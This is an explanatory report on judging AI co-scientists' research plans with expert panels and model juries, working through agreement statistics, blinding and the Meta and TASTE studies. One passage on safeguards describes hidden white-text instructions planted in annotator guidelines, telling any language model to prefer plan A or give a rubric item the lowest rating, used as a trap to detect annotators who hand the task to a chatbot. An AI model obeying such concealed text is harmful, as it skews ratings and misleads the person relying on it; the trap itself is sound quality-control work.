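# Evaluating AI co-scientists with expert panels and model juries

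## What is being judged, and what would make the judgement fair

An AI co-scientist is an AI system that helps researchers by proposing hypotheses, research plans or experiments. Some are single language models, and others run several language-model agents side by side to search the literature, compare rival explanations and merge the results into one proposal. Two of the best known, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 (张, *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, 2026). Developers need to know whether a new version makes better proposals than the old one, but nobody can mark a proposal right or wrong before the research is done. So developers ask human specialists which proposal they prefer, or prompt other language models to grade the proposals.

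Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used both an expert panel and a model jury in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, and published enough figures for outsiders to check one method against the other. The team, led from Meta, trained an open-weight language model called Qwen-3-30B to write research plans, rewarding it for plans that scored well against a checklist. Then 25 machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the untrained model's on 100 problems. Three experts judged each problem, spending 45 minutes each, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. For problems from medicine and other sciences, three language models graded the plans without any experts. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

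### A plan with no answer key

The system receives a research goal, which consists of a problem and the constraints a solution must respect. It returns a research plan, which is a written proposal for pursuing that goal. Raters judge the plan before anyone carries it out. In the Meta study, a plan could be up to 750 words long.

One of the goals was to design a framework that rewrites the documentation for software tools, based on what happens when language models try the tools. Models often call outside software, such as a search engine or a database, and learn how to do so from manuals written for people. These manuals have gaps, contradictions and errors. The framework had to run without human help, handle a large number of tools, and keep up as the tools changed.

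The untrained model proposed attaching a logger to every tool, comparing the logged calls with the manual about every six hours, and having a second language model draft corrections wherever the two differed. The trained model's plan also logged calls, but it added a small agent that invents and runs its own calls, so that the system learns about features nobody has used yet. It would try each rewritten passage on 5% of new calls before adopting it. It also had many more components, including a graph linking tools that fail in similar ways. The trained model's plan would probably find more errors, but it is more work to build, and a reader who cares about that could reasonably prefer the untrained model's plan.

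A published solution does not settle the question either. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a method called DRAFT that closely matches the goal. It simulates varied uses of a tool, including edge cases and errors, and uses the results to revise the tool's manual. The goal probably came from DRAFT, though Goel and colleagues do not name the source. But if DRAFT works, that shows only that one approach works, and a plan that takes another approach might do as well or better.

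Comparing plans by building both systems and measuring them would have required 200 research projects for the 100 goals in the Meta study, and each result would have depended on the builder's skill as well as on the plan. Medicine is harder still. The lay summary in the conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* points out that medical experiments can be slow and expensive and can involve human subjects. Letting a half-trained system learn by trial and error could therefore hurt someone. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost, whereas biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative.

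### Panels, rubrics, judges and juries

An expert panel is a group of human specialists who rate or compare plans. They may know what tends to go wrong in their field, but their time is scarce, so Goel and colleagues could run a panel only once, at the end of the project.

A rubric is a list of requirements, called rubric items, for one research goal. The grader marks each item as satisfied or not. The tool-documentation rubric, which a language model drew up from the source paper, has ten items. Some repeat what the goal states, such as full automation. Others are not in the goal, such as learning by trial and error, or stopping edits to a manual once successive versions hardly differ. The grader may also see a reference solution, hidden from the system under test, that summarizes how the source paper solved the problem.

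A model judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs (often called "LLM-as-a-judge"). A model jury combines several judges by averaging their scores or counting their votes. The jury in the Meta study consisted of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, and its members did not always agree. On the untrained model's documentation plan, Claude-4-Sonnet marked four of the ten items as satisfied, while the other two models each marked two. One disputed item was full automation. The plan stated that it needed no human annotation, but it relied on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro failed the item because of this contradiction, while Claude-4-Sonnet passed it.

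### Four demands on a fair judgement

School exam designers have long faced a version of this problem. Under the standards in the National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), a test that decides whether a pupil graduates must be reliable, valid and fair. For research plans, it helps to split "fair" into four testable demands: validity, reliability, neutrality and scope.

A score is valid if it tracks the quality that matters, so somebody first has to say which quality that is. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) uses a framework from political science that runs from a broad concept, through a precise definition and a scoring procedure, to the scores. In the Meta study, the broad concept was a good research plan, and the precise definition was how useful the plan would be if an average graduate student in machine learning had to carry it out. The study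 deliberately left out novelty because the goal came from the researcher. An evaluation can go wrong at any stage, and a panel that answers the narrow question perfectly may still miss what a laboratory head cares about.

Two forms of evidence for validity are especially important here. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with another measure of the same thing, as when a jury's verdicts match a panel's. Predictive validity means that the scores forecast something observable, such as whether the plan works. Convergence is much easier to show, but it is only as informative as the measure used for comparison. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that researchers often treat human ratings as a gold standard without asking whether the ratings were any good. A bad plan can therefore be rated well. The computational biologist Ross King told 张 that AI-written experimental protocols can look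 complete and still be unreliable at the bench, much as a novice with a soufflé recipe seldom makes a perfect soufflé.

Reliability means that a second panel or jury would reach the same result. Random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity, so an instrument can be high in one and low in the other. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small model judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. The terms are not used consistently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" as a broader term that covers validity, resistance to bias, independence of errors and ease of audit.

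Neutrality means that no system gains from features unrelated to quality. The usual ones are length, writing style, the order in which the rater sees the plans, and whether the judge belongs to the same model family as the system that wrote the plan. The glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) similarly defines bias in testing as irrelevant components of a score that affect some groups of test takers more than others. This uneven effect is important when comparing two systems. If a judge is equally harsh on every plan, the absolute scores are misleading but the comparison changes little, whereas a preference for long plans favours whichever system writes more.

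Order is the easiest of these to test, because the evaluator can swap the plans and ask again. Han and Kim did this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), using 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the replies of two anonymous chatbots. Their five model judges gave the same verdict after the swap in 78.5% to 89.4% of contests. Some of the changed verdicts reflect ordinary variation between runs, so the effect of order alone is smaller than the share of verdicts that changed.

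Style is harder to isolate, partly because humans respond to it too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that read only the surface form of two answers, and these could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. This does not show that the voters ignored substance, since better answers may also tend to look better. But a model judge could match people fairly often without considering substance at all.

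The scope of a conclusion should be limited to the sample of goals, raters and systems behind it. The Meta panel's goals came from highly rated papers at two machine-learning conferences, its members were machine-learning specialists, and they compared one model before and after training. Their preference is evidence about how training changed that model's plans for machine-learning research, but not about plans for tuberculosis research, even if the training method is similar.

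### Win rate, raw agreement and kappa

The most common summary of a comparison is the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which the rater prefers one system's plan. Evaluators who allow ties usually count each as half a win. The win rate doesn't account for margins, so a system that wins 70 comparisons narrowly and loses 30 badly has the same win rate as one that wins 70 easily and loses 30 narrowly.

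To find out whether two raters agree, the simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which they give the same answer. It can flatter badly. Suppose a panel and a model judge each compare a trained and an initial model's plans for 100 goals (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge prefers trained plan | Judge prefers initial plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel prefers trained plan | 81 | 9 | 90 |
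| Panel prefers initial plan | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the panel agree on 81 + 1 = 82 of the 100 goals. A judge that picked the trained plan at random 90% of the time, without reading the plans, would agree with the panel just as often on average. Both would choose the trained plan on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of goals and the initial plan on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance,

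κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and the numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters reached. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. In the table, κ = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If the 82 agreements were split evenly, 41 for each plan, with still 9 disagreements in each direction, chance agreement would drop to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64.

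*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%, about whether the dog was fit to breed. Kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every dog was fit. If the same 53 agreements had been split more evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa would have been 0.77. In the Meta study, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet agreed 95% of the time on which medical plan was sounder, but their kappa was 0.07.

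A low kappa in a lopsided sample therefore does not prove that the judge is guessing, because few cases could have shown otherwise. In the invented table, the informative cases are the few goals, ten in all, where the panel preferred the initial plan, and the judge spotted one of them. Kappa values are also hard to compare between samples with different balances, and Kowalska and colleagues warn that the cut-offs for labels such as "fair" and "good" are somewhat arbitrary.

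### Agreement on single plans and agreement on systems

A scientist choosing between two plans for next year's work needs a judge with good item-level agreement, meaning agreement on single plans or pairs of plans. A developer choosing between two versions of a model only needs system-level agreement, meaning agreement on which system is better overall. System-level agreement can be high even when item-level agreement is poor, provided that the errors on individual plans largely cancel out.

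Say that one system truly has the better plan for a fraction w of goals, and that a judge picks the better plan with probability q, erring equally often whichever system deserves to win. The win rate the judge reports will then average

0.5 + (2q − 1)(w − 0.5)

With w = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the stronger system wins 54% of contests. The judge is wrong on 40% of pairs, which shrinks the stronger system's lead but does not reverse it. The standard error is about five percentage points over 100 goals, too large to detect this lead reliably, but only about one point over 2,500 goals, which is small enough. Adding goals does not correct for a judge whose errors systematically favor one system. If the judge always prefers the longer plan, and the weaker system writes the longer plan for 80% of goals, the weaker system will win about 80% of contests regardless of the number of goals.

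Real judges show both patterns. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of chatbot behaviour on five traits. For single samples, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 chatbots raised agreement substantially overall, but agreement on deference remained poor, which suggests that the model judges and the humans understood that trait differently.

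Han and Kim found the same unevenness in rankings. Item-level agreement with the human votes was low for all five judges, with a median kappa of 0.22. This somewhat understates agreement, because each contest had only one user's vote and every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Han and Kim also used each judge's verdicts to rank nine chatbots and compared the order of all 36 pairs with the human ranking. Two judges differed from the human ranking on two pairs each, two differed on six each, and GPT-6 Luna differed on 15, close to the average of 18 for a random ordering.

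## How an expert preference study works

The expert panel in the Meta study was used to test whether training on rubric scores makes a model write better research plans. The experts compared plans from the model with and without this training, without knowing which version had written each plan.

### What each expert did

The 25 experts ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. Their 100 research goals came from a test set of 685, which Goel and colleagues had extracted from papers that NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025 selected for talks or "spotlights", roughly the top 2%. Three experts on the topic gave ratings for each goal, for a total of 300 ratings, or 12 per expert on average.

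For each rating, an expert read the goal and two plans, A and B. The instructions explained that AI had written both, and asked the expert to imagine having this goal and decide which plan they would rather follow. The expert then picked the better plan on five criteria: requirements, soundness, clarity of execution, feasibility and predicted outcomes. Experts could answer "neutral", but the instructions asked them to do so sparingly and otherwise give their best guess. The instructions also included short examples of how to apply the criteria. In one, a plan that retrains a model does not meet the requirements because the goal calls for a method without training. In another, a plan that merely announces the use of a "World Model" is not clear, because a student would not know how to get one.

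The expert then scored each plan from 1 to 10 overall for its usefulness to an average graduate student. A 3 meant the plan would do such a student more harm than good, a 6 meant it seemed useful but was sometimes vague or mistaken, and an 8 meant it was clear and had only minor mistakes. The expert also wrote a short justification and rated their own confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (they knew the related work well and had checked the details).

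After recording their preferences, experts rated the importance of each of the goal's ten rubric items and marked whether each plan satisfied it. Experts were instructed not to change their preferences at this stage. The order is important because reading the rubric first would have hinted at the published solution and biased experts toward plans that resembled it.

Experts had 45 minutes for each rating, in which they had to read two plans, make 38 judgements and write a justification. The judgements covered five criteria, two overall scores, a confidence rating, ten ratings of rubric items and twenty checks of items against plans. Experts had time to read both plans carefully, but probably not to search the literature or check whether a proposed method would work as promised. The instructions also set a target of 500 goals, five times the number in the published results. At the same pace,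 that would have taken 1,125 hours.

### What the experts preferred

| Criterion | What the expert decided | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Which plan would be more useful to an average graduate student | 70.0% |
| Requirements | Which better addresses everything in the goal | 77.1% |
| Soundness | Which investigates more thoroughly, with robust tests | 72.5% |
| Predicted outcomes | Which would lead to better results if followed exactly | 73.4% |
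| Clarity | Which makes it clearer what to do, how and why | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall figure has a margin of error of 5.3 points. The mean score was 7.89 for the trained model's plans and 7.31 for the untrained model's. Both averages fall between "useful but sometimes vague" and "clear with minor mistakes", so the training improved plans that the experts already considered usable.

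The criteria can favor different plans, and one research goal shows how an expert could weigh them. The goal was to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The untrained model's plan was to group similar patterns of activity with a standard clustering algorithm. The trained model's plan was to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activity using only a few units at a time, and then run tests that switch those units off. One expert found the untrained model's plan clearer and more feasible, and noted that the other needed more computing power and setup. The same expert still scored the trained model's plan 8 and the untrained model's plan 7, because the extra work would produce more stable and more understandable components. A student with one graphics card could agree with all of these observations and still choose the untrained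 model's plan.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the weighting. If all five criteria count equally, the trained model's average win rate is 60.6%, not 70%. The three criteria it won average 74.3%, and the two it lost average about 40%. Let clarity and feasibility together have weight w, half each, and let the other three share the rest equally. The average is then

74.3 − 34.3w

This equals 70% when w is about 0.13 and 50% when w is about 0.71. These weights are only rough, because experts did not average win rates to get their overall scores. But they suggest that clarity and feasibility counted for much less than the 40% they would have under equal weighting.

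The list of criteria favors some plans over others. Requirements, soundness and predicted outcomes can all reward thoroughness, so a plan that covers more ground may win all three for that reason alone. If the study had split feasibility into cost, time and staffing, the untrained model might well have won four of the seven criteria with the same plans.

### How firm is the 70%?

The published margin of 5.3 points is about what 300 independent ratings would give. This can be checked with the usual formula for a 95% interval around a win rate p from n ratings:

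±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 300, the result is ±5.2 points.

But only 25 people made those ratings, and an expert who likes detailed plans on one goal will probably like them on the next. The standard correction uses the design effect, the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per expert and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same expert. With 12 ratings each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. The 300 ratings then carry as much information as about 143 independent ones, and the margin grows by a factor of √2.1, to about ±7.5 points.

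The value of 0.1 is a guess, but not an extreme one. It would arise if the experts' individual rates of choosing the trained model varied around 70% with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

The overall result holds even if every expert voted the same way all 12 times. That would leave 25 independent votes and an interval of about 52% to 88%, which is still above 50%. The results for single criteria are less certain. With the same design effect of 2.1, the interval for feasibility is 28.5% to 44.3%, so the trained model's plans do seem to be less feasible. The interval for clarity is 35.6% to 51.8%, which includes 50%, so the experts may not have a general preference on clarity.

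This problem is more severe in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing AI and human peer reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. The reviews contained 2,960 items, but items about the same paper share a manuscript and often a judge, so the main analysis treats the 82 papers as the sample. Treating the items as independent would have made the intervals about six times narrower (√(2,960/82) ≈ 6).

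Ratings can also cluster by goal. If the trained model was better on some goals and worse on others, and the experts could see which, the three experts on a goal would tend to vote together. Goel and colleagues report that the unanimous verdicts went 31 to 2 in favor of the trained model. Independent votes would produce nearly the same split, so it is not evidence of strong consensus. If each of three independent votes had a 70% chance of going to the trained model, all three would go to it on 0.7³ = 34.3% of goals and against it on 0.3³ = 2.7%, or about 34 to 3 over 100 goals. Experts who agreed perfectly about every goal would have produced 70 to 30.

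The same counts give a rough kappa between experts, which the paper does not report. All three pairs of experts agree on a unanimous goal and one of the three agrees on a split goal, so with 33 unanimous goals and 67 split ones, the average agreement between two experts is 0.33 + 0.67/3 = 0.553. The agreement expected by chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so kappa is (0.553 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about −0.06. The standard error is about 0.06, so the result is consistent with a little real consensus, but not with much.

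These calculations assume three votes per goal and no ties, but ties could change the result. Experts scored in whole points and the averages were close, so some of them must have been tempted to give both plans the same score. Suppose that 10% of the ratings were ties and that each tie counted as half a win. A 70% win rate would then mean 65% wins, 10% ties and 25% losses, and independent votes would produce about 27 unanimous verdicts for the trained model and 2 against. The actual 33 would be slightly above that prediction. With 20% ties, the prediction drops to about 22 to 1, and the actual count would be evidence of real consensus. Missing ratings could raise or lower the prediction. Two votes are unanimous more often than three, so the number of unanimous verdicts expected by chance would be higher if the study counted goals with only two ratings, and lower if it left them out.

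It is also somewhat unclear what the 70% measures. The results section gives it as a share of annotations, and the abstract as a share of research goals. These shares can differ. If each of 100 goals received three votes with no ties, and the trained model won 210 of the 300 votes, including all three on 31 goals and none on 2, it would have won 50 goals by two votes to one and lost 17 by the same margin. A majority of experts would then have preferred it on 81 goals, not 70.

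Experts still tend to prefer the trained model's plans overall, but their votes give a scientist limited information about any single goal. If the votes are independent, a fourth expert would choose the trained model's plan for a goal with a probability of about 70%, however the first three voted.

### Safeguards

Blinding is the most basic safeguard. The experts saw the plans labeled only A and B, so any expectation that training helps could not lead them to favor the trained model. But the labels did not hide the models' writing styles. In three of the machine-learning examples that Goel and colleagues print, the untrained model's plan opens with its purpose ("To develop", "To understand") and the trained model's opens with "Design a". An expert reading a dozen pairs could easily learn to tell the two models apart. This would not reveal which one had been trained, but an opinion formed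 on the first few goals could carry over to the rest, which is one way the same expert's ratings can become correlated.

Random order keeps a preference for the first or second plan from consistently favoring one model. The prompt for the model judges states that the order is random, but the experts' instructions don't. The paper prints the experts' ratings for two goals, and on both, plan A is the untrained model's for all three experts. Two goals are too few to prove that the order was fixed, and someone may have relabeled the plans for publication. If the trained model's plan did always come second, a preference for second plans would have raised its win rate. That preference could not explain the whole pattern, though, because the same experts preferred the untrained model's plan on feasibility.

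The study capped the length of the plans but did not make them equally long. During training, the model lost reward if its plan exceeded 750 words, and the untrained model almost always stayed within that limit. This keeps the trained model from winning by writing three times as much, but it can still win by fitting more detail into the same space. On a goal about decoding brain signals, one expert praised the trained model's plan for giving details such as the optimizer and the learning rate. Such details take up half a line, and a student would probably have to tune them anyway.

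Experts matched to a topic are more likely to notice a technical flaw, and their confidence ratings are a partial check on the matching. On the two goals with printed ratings, every expert rated their confidence 4 or 5. But specialists may also know how the problem was eventually solved, even though the instructions did not require them to have seen the source paper. One expert preferred the sparse autoencoder partly because that approach had more support. That judgment draws on legitimate expertise, but it also favors plans that resemble what the field later adopted.

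The experts also may not do the work themselves. In a pilot, Goel and colleagues caught an annotator using a language model. They then had the annotation service announce and enforce a strict ban, and added a warning that they would detect violations and discard the ratings. They also hid traps in the instructions, in white text that a person would probably overlook but would copy when pasting the document into a chatbot. One trap was an instruction to include the phrase "light-weight to create" in the justification. Others were instructions for any language model to prefer plan A on soundness and feasibility, or to sometimes give a rubric item the lowest rating.

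These traps catch only careless copying. An annotator who pasted just the two plans or uploaded a screenshot would avoid them. If experts hand the task to a chatbot, any later test of whether model judges agree with experts would partly compare models with models, which would make the model judges look better than they are.

### Pairs, scores and rankings

Goel and colleagues used pairwise choices on the five criteria and absolute scores for overall usefulness. A pairwise choice is easier to make because the expert does not need a fixed idea of what a score of 7 means. But it doesn't show how good either plan is, so a system can win every comparison with plans that nobody should follow if its rival's plans are worse.

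Absolute scores show the level of quality, but experts use the scale differently. On the sparse-autoencoder goal, one expert gave the untrained model's plan a 5 and the trained model's a 7, while another gave them a 7 and a 9, the same two-point gap. If the first expert had scored only the trained model's plan and the second only the untrained model's, both plans would have received a 7. Having each expert score both plans avoids this problem because an expert's strictness or leniency cancels out in the difference between the two scores. It still affects the averages, so the mean of 7.89 depends on how generous these 25 experts were.

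A third option is to have experts rank several plans at once. Four plans contain six pairs, so an expert who ranks them provides six comparisons after reading four plans, whereas six separate comparisons would involve reading twelve. Ranking saves more reading as the number of systems grows. Comparing 20 systems in pairs takes 190 comparisons per goal, or about 430 hours if three experts spend 45 minutes on each. However, the expert must keep several dense technical proposals in mind, and is likely to order the middle of a long ranking carelessly. The six comparisons are also not independent, because misreading one plan affects three of them. Pairs are the sensible choice for comparing two versions of one model. Ranking would have been worthwhile if the study had also included other companies' models or a human researcher's plan.

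### Better than what?

The untrained model was the right baseline for testing whether the training worked. Both plans came from the same underlying model, so the difference in the experts' preferences is hard to attribute to anything but the training. It is a poor baseline for judging the plans against what a researcher could get elsewhere, because Qwen-3-30B is fairly small and a large improvement on it may still leave a system behind the leading models. In the model jury's rubric grades on machine-learning goals, the untrained model satisfied about 26% of the items, the trained model 31% and GPT-5-Thinking 46%.

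In the ICML 2026 version, Goel and colleagues also compare the trained model with Grok-4-Thinking, a stronger and much larger model from xAI. Experts preferred the trained model's plans on 59.6% of goals. With 300 ratings and the same design effect as before, the interval would run from about 52% to 68%, so this lead is much less certain than the lead over the untrained model. It is still the more impressive result, because it means a small open model can match or beat a frontier system from mid-2025 at this task.

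The two win rates also allow a rough estimate of how often Grok-4-Thinking would beat the untrained model, a comparison that neither covers. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking systems from pairwise results, gives each system a strength and assumes that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The trained model's odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, against the untrained model and 59.6 to 40.4, or 1.48, against Grok-4-Thinking. Grok-4-Thinking's odds against the untrained model should then be 2.33/1.48 = 1.58, a win rate of 61%. This assumes that a single strength describes each system. The split between soundness and feasibility is a reason to doubt that assumption, since a system's chance of winning may depend on whether its rival is thorough or simple.

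Neither comparison includes a plan written by a person, so the panel cannot show whether the trained model plans as well as a competent researcher. The reference solutions would have been poor substitutes for human plans, because the language model that summarized the source papers left out many important details. By contrast, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compares the AI reviewers with both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated human reviewer of the same paper, which shows whether an AI reviewer beats only the worst human reviewer or also the best.

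That study's 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, took 469 hours to produce 109 assessments, or about 4.3 hours each, and a second scientist assessed only 27 of the 82 papers. At that pace, the Meta panel would have produced 52 ratings instead of 300 in its 225 hours. Each rating would have been more careful, but the margin of error around a 70% win rate would have been about 12 points, even with no clustering.

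## How far experts agree, and what sways them

The Meta panel's votes showed little sign of agreement about which plan was better for a particular goal. A more careful procedure should bring the experts closer together if they disagreed because they were rushed or misread the plans, but probably not if they wanted different things from a research plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tried such a procedure on proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Experts rated proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their ratings. The purpose was to build a benchmark for language models, and the best model matched 60% of the experts' final choices.

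### Rating alone, then talking it over

The ten experts had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety and came from a research fellowship and an independent research center. They judged 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers had never tested for. The proposals were about 250 words, a third of the limit in the Meta study.

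For each question, four researchers gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea at the level of a full-time researcher), and marked their confidence for that question as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores and confidence. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions, or ten minutes per proposal.

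To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who had not heard the first researcher's arguments. Persuasion within a pair therefore could not inflate measured agreement. Researchers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Weak | Medium | Strong | All |
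|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| Agreement after discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only where the researcher was strongly confident, not overall. Averaging the first scores of two discussion partners did not have the same effect (57%), so the researchers seem to have learned something from talking that their separate scores did not contain.

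The evidence for this is weak, though. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points even if the comparisons were all independent, and the nine-point rise from 59% could easily be chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that researcher's agreement with others hardly changed, from 59% across all solo ratings to 62% for strongly confident ratings after discussion. The other six contributors rose from individual rates of 45% to 61% to a combined rate of about 75%, but on only 28 comparisons.

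### Keeping only the clear cases

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also paired proposals from different questions, which created many more candidates, and used each proposal at most ten times. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the chosen preference 77% of the time.

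To calculate that figure, Baig and colleagues picked a score for each proposal separately, from researchers outside the original discussion, and checked which proposal scored higher. They did this because often no other researcher had rated both proposals when the two answered different questions. Some researchers are stricter than others, which adds noise, so the method probably understates agreement a little. The paper also reports 83% agreement for pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. On the other hand, Baig and colleagues justified their filters by showing that they raised agreement, then estimated the final agreement from the same ratings, which tends to overstate it. The result also depends on which pairs are dropped to meet the ten-appearance limit, and random choices gave anything from 70% to 82%.

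The case for filtering is that the unfiltered preferences are close to useless as a test. Suppose that each expert independently picks the proposal that most experts would prefer with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% implies that p is about 0.62. A perfect judge, one that always picked the proposal most experts would prefer, would therefore match a single expert's choice about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that guessed. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the test could barely distinguish the two.

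Noise can also make two systems look equal. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared the model's proposals with paraphrased proposals by human researchers, and each side won about half the time. The raters also agreed with each other only about half the time, and choosing at random would give any two systems a 50% win rate. The even split is therefore weak evidence that the model had caught up with the humans, and Baig and colleagues reasonably attribute it mostly to noise.

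The case against filtering is that it removes most of the decisions people have to make. A research manager often has to choose between several projects on the same problem. The study produced about 540 judgments of this kind (45 questions, three pairs each, four researchers), and only 19 passed the confidence and score filters. Most of the rest were close calls. Of all the scores the researchers gave, 72% were a 2 or a 3, so a gap of two points was unusual. In the final benchmark, 74 of the 92 pairs compare proposals for different questions. The 77% therefore shows that experts can often tell which of two proposals another person found very good and which that person found poor, but it is weak evidence of how they would choose between two decent ones.

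Each label also rests on one person's opinion. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three researchers supplied 79. Agreement from others shows that these opinions were not purely personal, but confidence is an odd way to choose whose opinion counts. Researchers from the same two organizations may be confident about the same things because they have read the same papers and learned from the same people.

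I would rather a study published both figures than chose between them.

The Meta study, by contrast, kept every rating, so its 70% includes the close calls. Its experts also rated their confidence, so Goel and colleagues could report the win rate among confident experts alongside the overall rate. Comparing the two would show whether the preference is stronger when experts are more confident.

### Agreement in other studies

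Other measurements mostly fall between the two TASTE figures. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each compared two research reports from an automated system that had developed an idea and run small experiments on it. Five people judged each of ten pairs of reports, and two people judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time on average. That is close to the 60% agreement that a four-to-one split on every pair would produce.

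Two studies measured agreement by correlating experts' scores. In *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from six systems without knowing which system had produced each idea. Their scores correlated at 0.57 on average, and they agreed least on soundness.

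A correlation can be converted into agreement on pairs. If both experts' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at r, they will put two randomly chosen proposals in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For 0.56 and 0.57, this is about 69%.

Peer review provides a baseline for how often experts agree. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When two sets of reviewers ranked the same two papers from a conference, they put them in the same order 61% of the time. This measures agreement between individual reviewers, not how often a second committee would accept the same papers. These reviewers judged finished papers, so missing results cannot be the only reason experts disagree about plans.

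| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues, first ratings | Safety proposals from one system | 53% |
| Meta panel | Plans from two versions of one model | about 55%, estimated from vote counts |
| Artiles and colleagues | Reports from an automated system | 58% |
| Bao and colleagues | Conference papers | 61% |
| *IdeaScientist* | Proposals from nine systems | about 69%, converted |
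| *InsightPro* | Ideas from six systems | about 69%, converted |
| Baig and colleagues, filtered | Safety proposals, clear cases only | 77% |

Agreement depends on how much the proposals differ in quality, and nine systems probably produce a wider range than one, so the higher agreement in the lower rows doesn't show that those experts were better. A correlation of 0.56 means that differences in quality that both experts see account for 56% of the variation in scores, and noise and personal taste account for the other 44%. If the same experts judged proposals with half the spread in quality, the correlation would drop to about 0.24, and agreement on pairs to 58%. A difference in spread alone could explain most of the gap between the studies.

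A developer's claim that a model judge agrees with experts "as well as experts agree with each other" is meaningful only if both levels of agreement are measured on the same proposals. The claim is also easier to satisfy when the experts hardly agree.

### Preferences that experts share

Adding experts reduces random disagreement but does not remove a preference that most of them share. The largest study of such preferences is a survey by Bao and colleagues, who invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses based on their own papers. A language model extracted the scientific puzzle from each paper, and 26 models proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. Each author was asked to rate five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. 6,749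 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Bao and colleagues then compared each scientist's ratings of different hypotheses, so that generous and harsh raters would not distort the result. With the other ratings held constant, a hypothesis rated one point higher on probability was rated 0.31 points higher on willingness to pursue. The increase was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis would therefore have to be rated about two and a half points more novel to make up for being rated one point less probable. Scientists in biology and medicine put somewhat more weight on probability than social scientists did.

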